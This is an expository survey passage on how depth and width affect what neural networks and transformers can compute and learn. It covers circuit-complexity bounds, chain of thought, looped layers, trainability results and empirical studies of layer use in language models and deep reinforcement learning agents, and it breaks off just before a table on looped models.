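If a single position is wide enough to hold the whole input, attention can gather everything there and the feedforward network can do the remaining computation. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) show in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* that two layers can distinguish one ring of $n$ points from two rings if the width is proportional to $n$. Under the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, narrow models would need on the order of $\log n$ layers. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* that narrow transformers need logarithmic depth for connectivity.

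This is consistent with the result that fixed-depth transformers stay in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ at any polynomial width, because Yehudai and colleagues let the feedforward network compute any function of the numbers at one position. A transformer that gathered a whole pointer list at one position could then follow all $k$ pointers inside that network, but the work would be just as sequential as before. If the feedforward networks also have a fixed depth, the $\mathrm{TC}^0$ limit applies again. So this kind of width reduces how many times positions have to communicate, but not necessarily the total number of steps.

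Even with such powerful feedforward networks, some tasks require a lot of width. Yehudai and colleagues give each position one point's list of connections and use numbers of about $\log n$ bits. Detecting whether a directed network contains two points that link to each other then requires the product of width, precision, heads and layers to be at least proportional to $n$. This bound doesn't depend on any conjecture, and it still applies at logarithmic depth. Checking whether fragments of a route fit together into a single tour that uses every connection once is harder. If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds, models with fewer than about $\log n$ layers need a width of nearly $n^2$ to do this.

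Wide, shallow transformers are also faster than deep, narrow ones of similar size. On graphs of 50 and 100 nodes, Yehudai and colleagues compared models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. Accuracy was about the same, but the shallow models took much less time to train and run.

Depth and width can be interchangeable for approximating functions that have no sequential structure. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) gives a construction for functions of limited steepness in which only the product of depth and width matters, provided the model has at least six blocks and a minimum width. Halving the number of blocks then requires about twice the width.

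### Writing down intermediate steps

A language model can also write intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use everything written so far. To follow $k$ pointers, the model can write down each position it reaches and look up the next one from there.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any logic circuit with $T$ gates by writing on the order of $T$ tokens. Each token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and the feedforward network combines them. Fixed precision and a width proportional to $\log n$ are enough, where $n$ is the input length. With polynomially many tokens, the model can solve every problem in $\mathrm{P}$, which fixed-depth transformers with fixed precision provably can't do without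 intermediate tokens. The model's position encoding contains the list of gates, so the construction uses a different model for each input length.

A short chain of thought adds very little power. With $\log_2 n$ written bits, there are only $n$ possible chains, and a circuit of fixed depth can check them all in parallel and keep the one the model would write. A model that writes on the order of $\log n$ tokens therefore stays in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ (or $\mathrm{AC}^0$, if the precision is fixed), while the same number of additional layers is enough to recognize regular languages and solve graph connectivity. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed earlier that a chain whose length is proportional to $n$ does add power.

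A single-layer model can't use doubling in its written steps either. Sanford and colleagues proved that it must write at least $k$ tokens for $k$ hops, unless the product of its width, number of heads and precision is at least on the order of $n/k^6$. By contrast, written steps efficiently replace depth on the task of Chen and colleagues, which a one-layer model can solve by writing $L$ tokens, with a width that grows only like a power of $\log n$.

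### Running the same layers in a loop

Every round of doubling performs the same operation, so the rounds don't need separate weights. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that one layer, applied $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ times, can follow $k$ hops with constant width, at most three heads and numbers of about $\log n$ bits. This is the same depth that Sanford and colleagues needed with separate layers. For 1,000 hops, the options compare as follows:

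| Method | Separate layers | Layers applied in sequence | Width | Written tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling with separate layers | 11 | 11 | constant | none |
| Doubling in a loop | 1 | 11 | constant | none |
| Chain of thought | 1 | about 1,000 | small | about 1,000 |
| Whole text in one position | at most 2 | at most 2, plus the steps inside the feedforward network | proportional to $n$ | none |

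Looping a layer reduces the number of parameters but not the running time, and it reduces parameters only when the task repeats the same operation. Saunshi and colleagues show that one looped layer can imitate any transformer of the same depth, but it has to contain the attention heads and feedforward units of every distinct layer it replaces.

A looped layer with fixed precision can track five objects by composing $n$ rearrangements in $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds. For 1,024 rearrangements, the layer has a width of 54 and 14,442 feedforward units, and it runs ten times. Nearly all of these units store the results of combining the $120 \times 120$ pairs of rearrangements.

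When Saunshi and colleagues trained models on texts of 256 letters, one layer was 49 percent accurate at 16 hops, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A single layer applied six times reached 99.9 percent, as did six separate layers. Six rounds gave 99.5 percent at 32 hops, although the construction needs seven, so the formula isn't a strict minimum for texts of this length. Looped language models show smaller and less uniform gains.

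Loops can also replace the written steps of a chain of thought. Saunshi and colleagues proved that $m$ loops can simulate $m$ such steps if the input includes $m$ blank tokens and the model has a few more layers and is slightly wider. The number of sequential steps stays about the same, but the model no longer has to write out each intermediate result as a token.

Svete and colleagues showed that if a looped model has polynomially many blank tokens, logarithmic precision and a number of loops that grows like $(\log n)^d$, it can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve with depth on the order of $(\log n)^d$. With fixed precision, the equivalent circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. Increasing the width or precision further does not let the model solve more problems. Problems such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit probably can't be solved this way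 for any $d$, but they can be solved with a polynomially long chain of thought.

These proofs choose the weights by hand. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), a looped model can detect paths of up to $3^L$ steps after $L$ loops, or 729 steps after six. But the paper notes that such results don't determine how a layer trained with a fixed number of loops behaves when run for more.

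## Whether training can use the depth

Many of the results so far prove only that good weights exist. In practice the weights come from training, which usually starts from random values and improves them by gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The functions training reaches may be much simpler than the most complicated ones the network can represent.

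### Random networks have few linear pieces

The maximum number of linear pieces in a ReLU network grows exponentially with depth. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) calculated the average number for random weights and biases. With one input, the average number of pieces in an interval is roughly proportional to the interval's length times the number of units, and it hardly depends on how the units are arranged into layers.

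A unit adds a bend wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. With the usual random starting weights, the weighted sum has a moderate slope, so it can't rise and fall over a large range many times within a short interval. A random bias then produces only a few crossings. Each unit therefore adds roughly the same number of bends in any layer.

The result also applies to straight lines through an input space with many dimensions. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the pieces along such lines. Before training, the number of pieces was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then rose again. It never moved far from its initial value, even though the networks reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy.

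Later that year, Hanin and Rolnick, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extended the result to regions in $d$ dimensions. For $U$ units, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

$$\frac{(cU)^d}{d!},$$

where $c$ depends on the gradients and biases but not directly on the depth. They expect a total of about $U^d/d!$, the same as for a single hidden layer. For two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, that is 4,608 regions. By the lower bound that Montúfar and colleagues proved, well-chosen weights would give the same network more than 34 million.

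Hanin and Rolnick then trained this network to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, a task where having many regions should help. The number of regions increased, but only to a small multiple of 4,608. On the hardest version of the task, training essentially failed. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that some of their experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

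The theorem assumes that the gradients inside the network stay bounded and that the biases don't cluster too tightly. Both assumptions hold in a wide network with a sensible random initialization, but they aren't guaranteed to hold during training, so the evidence about trained networks comes from experiments on small ones.

### How a deep sawtooth falls apart

Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a deep network that computes a sawtooth, and most of the teeth disappeared. The tent map shows why the sawtooth is so fragile.

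Suppose its two output weights are 10 percent too large in every layer, 2.2 and $-4.4$ instead of 2 and $-4$. The peak of the tent is then 1.1 instead of 1. Wherever one layer's output is above 1, the next layer's output is negative, and every later output is exactly 0. Each layer removes one eleventh of the part of the interval where the output still oscillates. After 20 layers, the output is 0 on 82 percent of the interval.

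If the weights are 10 percent too small instead, the slopes in each layer are $\pm 1.8$, and the number of pieces grows roughly like $1.8^k$ rather than $2^k$. For $k = 20$, this leaves about an eighth as many pieces. Much smaller errors still make the output values wrong. With slopes of $\pm 2$, a shift of one millionth in the first layer's output grows to 0.52 after 19 more layers, which is about half the height of a tooth.

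To build a sawtooth, training would have to adjust all the layers together very precisely. Hanin and Rolnick argue that having many regions requires either very large gradients or highly coordinated ones, and that both seem hard for gradient descent to learn.

### Targets that give gradient descent no signal

Even when a deep network can represent a sawtooth exactly, the gradients used to train it may contain no useful information about the sawtooth. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved this in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* for a target that alternates between 1 and $-1$ on successive intervals of width $2^{-n}$.

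A short calculation for one input gives the main idea. They measure error by the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yg)$, where $y$ is the correct label and $g$ is the network's output. As long as the outputs stay between $-1$ and 1, the gradient for each weight is minus the average of

$$y(x)\cdot\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial w}.$$

Suppose the second factor changes with $x$ at a rate of at most $K$. Neighboring intervals have opposite labels, so their contributions almost cancel, and the average is at most $K/2^{n+1}$. For $n = 20$, that is less than half a millionth of $K$. For $n = 100$, it is about $4 \times 10^{-31}K$, far below the rounding error in calculating the average. Scaling up the gradient wouldn't help, because the rounding error would grow with it.

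The general theorem replaces the cancellation with an approximation argument. If the derivatives change slowly with the input, a depth-3 network can approximate them. So if no depth-3 network has noticeable correlation with the target, the derivatives have no noticeable correlation with it either, and gradient descent barely reduces the loss. A target is therefore learnable in this setting only if some depth-3 network approximates it at least weakly, beating a constant output of 0 by a margin that shrinks no faster than polynomially in $n$.

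This may sound as if depth beyond 3 were useless in practice, but the assumptions are strong:

- The inputs are uniform on a cube of fixed dimension $d$, and gradient descent uses exact averages over all of them.
- The numbers of parameters and steps are polynomial in $n$, and the network starts in a region where its derivatives behave well. The proof needs smooth activations, so it doesn't formally cover the ReLU.
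- The depth-3 networks in the comparison may have a width exponential in $d$. A target that even these can't weakly approximate must be extremely steep.

Malach and colleagues acknowledge that the steepness is what makes the target unlearnable. They also explain why a similar theorem would be much harder to prove for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon had shown in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can in principle carry out any efficient learning algorithm.

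A target function can be hard to learn even when a shallow network can compute it. One hidden layer is enough to compute parity, but Malach and colleagues show that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. These algorithms use approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples.

The theorem about gradient descent doesn't cover the depth-3 targets of Eldan and Shamir, Safran and Shamir, or Daniely, because networks with one hidden layer seem able to weakly approximate those targets. Whether deeper networks could learn them accurately was still open in early 2021.

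### Learning functions of distance

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, answered this question for the ball indicator from Safran and Shamir's experiments. The ball's radius is between 1 and 2, and the input distribution is the same in every direction. Their network has one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped units and an extra activation that clips the output to between 0 and 1. The hidden weights keep their random starting values, and gradient descent trains only the output weights.

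The width, number of examples and number of steps needed to reach any error $\epsilon$ are polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$. But for a certain heavy-tailed input distribution, any algorithm that returns an ordinary network with one hidden layer needs exponential time to get the mean squared error below about $1/d^4$. The extra activation therefore makes an exponential difference in running time, though only at high accuracy.

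Safran and Lee prove a second lower bound for bounded inputs, which applies only to standard gradient descent, whose running time must be exponential in roughly $d$ or $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, whichever is smaller. For a fixed error, this bound grows only polynomially with $d$. The guarantee for the stronger network is also far from practical, since it requires at least $12{,}000^4$ hidden units, or about $2 \times 10^{16}$.

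Fixed hidden weights leave open whether training can find useful features by itself. Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, trained both hidden layers on the cone-shaped target $\max(0, 1 - \|x\|)$. The first part of their network computes a single number,

$$F(x) = \text{average of } \|w\|\max(0, w\cdot x),$$

over its units' weight vectors $w$. The second part applies a trainable function of one variable to $F$. If the weight vectors point evenly in all directions, $F(x)$ is a multiple of $\|x\|$. In the plane, for example, vectors of length 1 give $\|x\|/\pi$. The second part then only has to learn $\max(0, 1-\|x\|)$ from $\|x\|$.

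The training algorithm is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, plus a limit on very large gradients. It reaches any error $\epsilon$ with a width and training time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$. For the heavy-tailed distribution Ren and colleagues use, no depth-2 network of polynomial width can reach an error below about $1/d^6$. The main difficulty in the proof is that a small error in the first part could grow exponentially during training. They show that the loss splits approximately into one term for each part, and that reducing one term barely changes the other.

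But the network's design already contains much of the solution. The network reduces each input to a single number, and its starting weights make that number nearly proportional to the input's distance from the origin. The theorem shows that training can keep and refine a useful feature, which is easier than discovering one.

### Learning one level at a time

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved the first result of this kind in which the required depth grows with the input. The inputs are $d$ numbers, each 1 or $-1$, where $d$ is a power of two. For $d = 8$, one of their targets is

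$$\begin{aligned} f(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big[&\tfrac12(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8) \\ &+ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8) + x_1x_2\cdots x_8\Big]. \end{aligned}$$

Training starts without information about how the inputs are grouped. With 1,024 inputs there are $2^{1024}$ possible products, so it can't test them all.

The network learns one layer at a time. Each layer forms all products of up to two available features and fits the target as a weighted sum of them, using gradient descent on one weight at a time. It then sets small weights to zero and passes the remaining products to the next layer. The first layer finds pairs such as $x_1x_2$, the second combines these into products of four, and so on. With 1,024 inputs, each layer forms only about 2.1 million products, and 11 layers are enough.

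This works because the target contains terms at every level. With 1,024 inputs, each of the ten levels contributes a tenth of the target's variance, so even the first layer gets a signal from the pairs. A shallow network can therefore weakly approximate the target, so the result is consistent with the one by Malach and colleagues. If the target were only the last product in the sum, over an unknown subset of the inputs, the first layer would get no signal.

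For the lower bound, Ren and colleagues show that a network of fixed depth and polynomial width behaves almost like a polynomial of degree much less than $\sqrt d$. At least a third of the target's variance comes from products of $\sqrt d$ or more inputs, which such a polynomial can't reproduce. The network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least $1/4$ for large enough $d$, while always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

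The theorem requires smooth activations and limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. With two hidden layers, the limit is below $d^{1/4096}$, which doesn't reach 2 until $d$ is $2^{4096}$. The upper bound on the number of examples is also loose. Ignoring constants, it exceeds $10^{34}$ per layer for 1,024 inputs. The theorem also applies only to a special network and algorithm, and whether ordinary training of all layers at once would work remains open. Still, this is the clearest proof so far that learning simple features first can make great depth useful.

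### Smaller weights and fewer examples

Depth can also help when width is unlimited. Training often penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favors functions that a network can represent with small weights. Changing the depth changes which functions those are.

*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) defines the weight size of a function at depth $L$ as the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by $L$. Its target function takes two unit vectors $x$ and $x'$ in $d$ dimensions and applies a sawtooth with $3d$ cycles to $\sqrt d\,(x\cdot x')$. A depth-3 network can approximate this function with a weight size of about $d^{5/2}$. At depth 2, the weight size is exponential in $d$, even with unlimited width.

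This difference affects how many examples the learner needs. A depth-2 network can fit $m$ examples exactly with weights of total size about $m^{(d+3)/(d-1)}$, which is nearly proportional to $m$ when $d$ is large. Unless $m$ is exponential in $d$, this is much smaller than the size needed to represent the target. A learner that favors small weights therefore selects a function that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere. At depth 3, small weights can represent the target, and on the order of $d^{15}/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough for an error of $\epsilon$.

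Parkinson and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, if depth 2 can learn a function from polynomially many examples, so can depth 3. But $d^{15}$ is already $10^{15}$ for ten dimensions, and the error they prove for depth 2 is only 0.0001. The target also gets steeper as $d$ grows. They assume that the learner finds a function with nearly the best balance of error and cost, and don't examine whether gradient descent would find one.

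The choice of cost also matters. Suppose a chain of single units has to multiply a positive number by one million. With $L$ layers, the cost is lowest when every weight is $10^{6/L}$, which makes it $10^{12/L}$. That is one million at depth 2, 10,000 at depth 3 and 100 at depth 6. The function is the same at each depth and every unit acts linearly, so the reduction comes entirely from splitting the multiplication into steps.

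The measure Nakhleh and Nowak use removes this effect by limiting the weights in the hidden layers, so its value for the chain is one million at every depth. Their result for functions of one variable also implies that a deep network with several inputs can't oscillate quickly along any single direction if its value under this measure is limited. This doesn't rule out a benefit of depth that appears only when several inputs interact.

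### Keeping signals at a usable size

Very deep networks also have a more basic problem. The effect of an early weight on the output is a product with one factor per layer. If each layer multiplies signals by the same gain, small differences in the gain become enormous:

| Gain per layer | After 100 layers |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.000027 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 13,781 |
| 2 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

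The early layers hardly learn when the product is tiny, and a small step in their weights changes the output completely when it is huge. The sawtooth network has a gain of 2 in every layer, so it belongs in the last row.

Suitable starting weights can keep the signal's average size constant from layer to layer. If a layer has $n$ inputs and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance $v$, the mean square of its weighted sums is $nv$ times that of its inputs, and the ReLU then halves it. A variance of $2/n$ therefore keeps the mean square constant, whereas $1/n$ halves it in every layer and shrinks the signal by a factor of about $10^{15}$ over 100 layers. Even with the right variance, random fluctuations accumulate. Hanin and Rolnick note that plain ReLU networks are numerically unstable unless the sum of $1/\text{width}$ over all hidden layers is small. For 100 hidden layers, this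 sum is 10 at width 10 and 0.1 at width 1,000.

Residual connections help because they add each layer's unchanged input to its output. A few plain layers with a gain of 0.01 each would wipe out the signal. With residual connections, each of these layers has a total gain between 0.99 and 1.01, so even 100 of them change the signal by less than a factor of three.

Normalization rescales a layer's values, for example to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If all the weights feeding into the layer grow by 10 percent, the normalized values stay the same, so errors of scale can't build up from layer to layer. Gradients can still grow or shrink as they pass back through the network, which is one reason to use both methods together.

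Many transformers normalize the input to each block and then add the block's output to the unnormalized signal. If the signal starts with length 1 and each block adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the signal's squared length grows by about 1 per block. After 100 blocks the signal has length about 10, so the hundredth block changes it by only about a tenth of its length.

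## What depth adds in trained models

If the later blocks of a transformer change its signal only slightly, a language model may gain little from having many of them. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared models with the same number of parameters but different shapes and found that shape had little effect on how well they predicted text. That same year, Yoav Levine and colleagues argued from theory that the useful depth of a transformer grows only with the logarithm of its width. Jackson Petty and colleagues reported in 2023 that deeper models of equal size were better at combining familiar elements in new ways, but that the benefit of each extra layer shrank quickly.

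### Trading width for depth at a fixed size

In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about 400 million parameters in seven shapes, from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640. They trained each model on about 8 billion tokens, with a learning rate tuned for its design, and measured its loss on new text. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Lowering the loss by 0.03 typically raises that probability by about 3 percent.

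The experiments also varied how the layers connect. A standard transformer adds each block's output to a single running signal. Hyper-connections keep four parallel signals and mix them between blocks. Attention residuals give each block a weighted average of all earlier blocks' outputs.

| Layers | Width | Loss, standard | Loss, attention residuals | Loss, hyper-connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
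| 16 | 1,216 | 2.759 | 2.751 | 2.729 |
| 32 | 896 | 2.782 | 2.718 | 2.699 |

Doubling the depth made the standard model slightly worse but made the models with attention residuals and hyper-connections slightly better. Both newer designs kept improving up to 70 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still gained from depth, but hyper-connections showed no clear gain, perhaps because the learning rate was not tuned at that size.

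These models had the same number of parameters but used different amounts of compute. Processing a 4,096-token text took about 3.0 trillion operations with 16 layers and 4.4 trillion with 70. The extra compute may explain part of the gain, but it can't explain all of it, because the standard model also used more compute as it got deeper and didn't improve.

Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that many large models are too deep. They trained models of 30 shapes, with up to 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298, while one with 64 layers of width 2,816 reached 2.417. At width 512, going from 16 to 24 layers raised the loss from 3.435 to 3.468, even though it increased the number of parameters by 25 percent.

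A lack of expressivity can't explain that increase. A 24-layer residual network can compute everything a 16-layer one can if eight of its blocks output zero. The deeper model must therefore have trained less well, possibly because every model used the same peak learning rate. Each shape had only one run, and the paper gives two different parameter counts for the 64-layer model, so this is weak evidence about the best shape.

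Some comparisons favor depth. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), adding six layers to a 12-layer language model of width 768 reduced the loss more per added parameter than widening the model to 1,152. But the six layers add only about 42 million parameters, compared with about 106 million for the extra width. Each added parameter helps less as more are added, so a per-parameter comparison favors the smaller addition. The paper warns against concluding that depth is generally better.

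Outside language modeling, the results depend heavily on the task:

- For planning delivery routes, *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) found that doubling the parameters by adding layers roughly halved the gap to the best routes. Doubling them by adding width left 76 to 85 percent of the gap.
- For a vision and language model of about 300 million parameters, *Falcon Perception* (2026) reports nearly equal scores for 42 layers of width 512 (54.0) and 20 layers of width 768 (53.2).
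- For recommending advertisements, *LLaTTE* (2026) found that extra depth became much more effective once the width reached about 256.

The last result resembles the theorems on minimum width but doesn't test them, because a narrow recommendation model still works, though it gains less from each layer.

### Many layers that average their errors

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation for the weak effect of shape. They fitted about 200 published results from the Chinchilla language models with a formula that has separate terms for width $m$, depth $\ell$ and the number of training tokens. The width term fell like $m^{-0.98}$ and the depth term like $\ell^{-1.2}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the second exponent. Both are roughly inverse proportions, so the part of the loss that depends on shape is about

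$$\frac{a}{m} + \frac{b}{\ell}$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$.

For a fixed number of parameters, $m^2\ell$ is roughly constant, so the sum is smallest when the width term is twice the depth term. From there, doubling the depth makes the network narrower by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and raises the sum by only 11 percent. Halving the depth raises it by 14 percent. Since these terms are only part of the total loss, a wide range of shapes should perform almost equally well, as Kaplan and colleagues found.

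Averaging across layers would produce the inverse proportion between excess loss and depth. Suppose each of the $\ell$ layers estimates the same correction with an independent error, and the residual connections add up these estimates, each scaled by $1/\ell$. The error of the average shrinks like $1/\sqrt\ell$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss shrinks like $1/\ell$.

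Liu and colleagues also considered whether the layers act as time steps of a smooth differential equation, as in a neural ODE. They trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When the 128-layer network used the same weights in every layer, its signal followed a smooth path, and the shallower networks' excess loss eventually fell like $1/\ell^3$ with depth $\ell$. When each layer had independent weights, the excess loss fell like $1/\ell$, as in the language models. In the language model Pythia-410m, successive middle layers changed the signal in nearly unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path.

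Averaging is a form of addition, so many layers used this way compute what one wide layer could. That would explain why trained language models don't show the exponential savings in the depth separation theorems, since those savings come from composition. But the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues chose their formula rather than deriving it, and they acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. Layers could also form a few groups with different functions and average only within each group.

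### Tracing a calculation through the layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured what individual layers contribute in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model on ten grade-school math problems, skipped one layer at a time, and recorded how the other layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed many later calculations, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers and almost none on the model's processing of later tokens.

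The second half of the layers still affects the next token. When Csordás and colleagues applied the model's output layer to its intermediate signals, the predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. They conclude that the later layers mostly adjust next-token probabilities and don't produce intermediate results for other steps to build on.

If a model composed its calculations layer by layer, it should use its later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift on math problems of increasing difficulty or on questions that require several lookups, using 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps to predict the signals in Qwen 2.5 14B from those in the shallower 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative position matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers.

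In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found the same underuse in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for long written reasoning. But transformers can avoid it, since small models that Csordás and colleagues trained only on math used later layers for later steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that some models reach a plausible answer in earlier layers on easier tasks, most clearly when training constrains them less.

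None of this contradicts the theorems about what transformers can compute at a given depth, because a trained model may not learn everything its architecture can compute. The measurements also leave out most of the sequential work a model can do by writing intermediate steps.

### What removing a layer can show

Removing layers seems to be a more direct test. Csordás and colleagues report that Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, though math performance suffered. Vedang Lad and colleagues found that skipping a layer or swapping two neighboring layers does little harm, except near the beginning and end of the model.

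Residual connections make it easy to test the effect of removing a block, because the signal can pass the missing block unchanged. If performance on a task collapses, the trained model relied on that block, but the block may be useful even if performance survives. For example, two blocks might hold the same fact, so that the model loses it only when both are removed. Similarly, if 80 blocks average their estimates, removing any one changes the result only slightly, though all 80 together may be much more accurate than ten.

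Removing layers from a trained model also can't show how well a shallower model would perform if trained from scratch. The shallower model might perform better, because its layers would learn to work without the missing ones. Removal also gives the next block an input unlike those it received in training, so part of the drop in performance may come from that mismatch.

*DepthBench* shows how removing a single layer can be a misleading test of whether depth is useful. On a set of easy science questions, removing one later layer usually did little harm to either the standard model or the one with hyper-connections, yet extra depth was worthwhile only with hyper-connections.

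Swapping layers distinguished the designs much better. Order is irrelevant when layers average independent estimates, but it usually matters in a composition, since $f(g(x))$ and $g(f(x))$ generally differ. Wang and colleagues swapped pairs of layers from the last three quarters of their 32-layer models. Swapping changed the loss by more than 15 percent for about 8 percent of pairs in the standard model, 35 percent with hyper-connections and 46 percent with attention residuals. Layer order mattered most in the designs that gained most from depth.

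### Reasoning problems with a known number of steps

Ordinary text contains few problems that need long calculations, so a model's average loss on it may hide a benefit of depth. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) generated grade-school math problems with a controlled number of operations. A typical problem defines many quantities in terms of one another, in random order, and asks for one of them. The model has to write a solution that computes the necessary quantities one at a time.

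They trained models of different shapes on problems with up to 21 operations, or up to 15 for an easier set, and also tested them on longer problems. The parameter counts below exclude embeddings. The last column shows results on the hardest test, with the question placed after the problem.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Average accuracy | Accuracy at 32 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
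| 4 | 1,920 | 177 million | 68.6% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 960 | 88 million | 90.3% | 82.2% |
| 12 | 768 | 85 million | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| 20 | 576 | 80 million | 94.0% | 87.4% |
| 20 | 832 | 166 million | 94.7% | 90.9% |

The 20-layer model with 80 million parameters did far better than a 4-layer model more than twice its size. But most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 layers, and going from 8 to 20 added less than four points to the average.

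The number of operations doesn't by itself determine the depth a model needs, because the model writes down each result before it computes the next. But it must first work out which quantities are necessary, which it does without writing anything down. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, at each layer, whether the model had identified a quantity as necessary. The classifiers were accurate at early layers for quantities directly connected to the question. For quantities up to eight links away, their accuracy rose in later layers.

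The depth needed seems to rise with the number of steps a model doesn't write out, as the theorems about sequential computation would suggest. Ye and colleagues caution that $t$ steps don't require exactly $t$ layers, since one layer may handle several. They also note that the model would need less depth if the training data included the planning as written text, which agrees with the theorems showing that a chain of thought can replace layers. None of these findings test the logarithmic depth bounds, which concern how depth must grow as problems become arbitrarily long.

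### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, usually using a shallow neural network with two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained much deeper networks to control simulated robots. The agent receives a goal, such as a location in a maze, but no demonstrations or hints about how to reach it. It learns by predicting which future states belong to the same attempt as its current state and action.

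The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal:

| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Training time, 4 layers | Training time, 64 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 308 | 762 | 10.0 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Humanoid robot | 13 | 649 | 1.5 hours | 11.0 hours |

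These comparisons hold the width fixed, so the deeper networks also have more parameters and use more compute. A separate comparison shows that size doesn't explain their advantage. On three tasks, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 2,048. The deeper network was also far smaller, because a weight matrix between two of the wide layers has 64 times as many weights as one between two of the narrow layers.

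Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself toward the goal, and with 16 it walked. In a maze with a wall, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, and some networks with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. Only the networks that evaluate actions had 1,024 layers. The network that chooses actions had 512, because its training became unstable at 1,024.

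Part of the benefit comes from better data, since a more capable agent explores more of its surroundings. To test whether depth also helps with learning, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by one agent. The deep network learned much more than the shallow one when the collecting agent was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped both with collecting good data and with learning from it.

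The gains don't extend to all reinforcement learning. Three standard algorithms did no better with more than four layers. When agents learned from a fixed data set, without further exploration, added depth mostly either didn't help or made performance worse. The method also depended on residual connections, normalization and a smooth activation called Swish, and depth helped much less when ReLU was used instead. These results show a large practical benefit of depth, but they don't test the depth separation theorems, because nobody has proved that shallow networks can't represent good strategies for these tasks.

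### Reusing layers at equal compute

Two recent looped language models, Huginn and Ouro, have about 3 billion parameters and often match much larger ordinary models. But each pass through the loop takes as much compute as running new layers, so a fair comparison has to count compute as well as parameters.

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) kept the total depth at 20 layers. The first two and last two layers run once, and the 16 steps in between use either 16 different layers or a shorter block that repeats. At a given width, all versions need nearly the same compute per token. The table shows how much worse the looped versions were at equal training compute, with each at its best size.

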